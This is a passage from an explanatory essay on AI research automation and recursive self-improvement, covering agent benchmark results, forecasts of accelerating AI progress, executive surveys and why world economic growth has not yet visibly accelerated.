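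*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, and each 1% gain had taken about 16 hours of human work. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, started from the already highly optimised record of March 2026 and made only small contributions. The contest covers one narrow problem that people had worked on for a long time, so agents might do better where easy gains remain.

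Before most of these data existed, forecasters considered a strong acceleration unlikely but possible. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 8%. That would cut today's doubling time of about four months to about six weeks. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. His estimate is compatible with the earlier ones because a system could do all the research and still find improvements no faster than before.

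### Why the economy has not followed

World output shows no acceleration, and the UN's growth figures for 2025 and 2026 are both below its average for the 2010s. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, both less than half a percentage point a year. Executives know their own plans, but they may be no better than anyone else at predicting what AI will be able to do by then.

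The economist Noah Smith writes on his blog Noahpinion that AI has become superhuman in most mental tasks while the world has remained "much the same". One explanation is that the research loop needs only narrow abilities. Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish the skills that improve algorithms from the broader skills that raise output. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but not whether a business strategy or a medical treatment works. AI could therefore accelerate in software and mathematics while improving much more slowly at most paid work. The WeirdML results are an early hint of this unevenness, but they come from a single test with only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

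Other delays come from outside the technology. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Output statistics may also miss some of AI's existing benefits. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would accept to give up AI chatbots, and the answers implied a benefit to users substantially larger than the companies' revenues.

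AI is still a small part of the economy, but AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. Suppose this revenue starts at 0.1% of world output, keeps tripling, and is all additional output. It would then add 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second, 1.8 in the third and 5.4 in the fourth. In the first two years, the effect would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary upswing. Fast growth in a single industry usually ends, and if the tripling stopped in the third year, the data up to then would be the same.

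Current output figures are therefore weak evidence against a restored feedback loop, and the steep figures from inside AI companies are weak evidence for one. Slow growth does show that AI has not yet replaced most human work, since many models imply that growth would jump when that happens, but few people claim it has.

Without such a jump, a restored loop could go unnoticed in world output for a long time. On a hyperbolic path, 1 divided by the growth rate falls by B every year. Starting from 3%, growth would reach only 3.6% after ten years if B were 0.55, Roodman's historical estimate. With the B of 0.14 from the model of a fully automated economy with a small fixed input, it would reach 3.1%. World growth has changed by more than that from one decade to the next since 1950 without AI.
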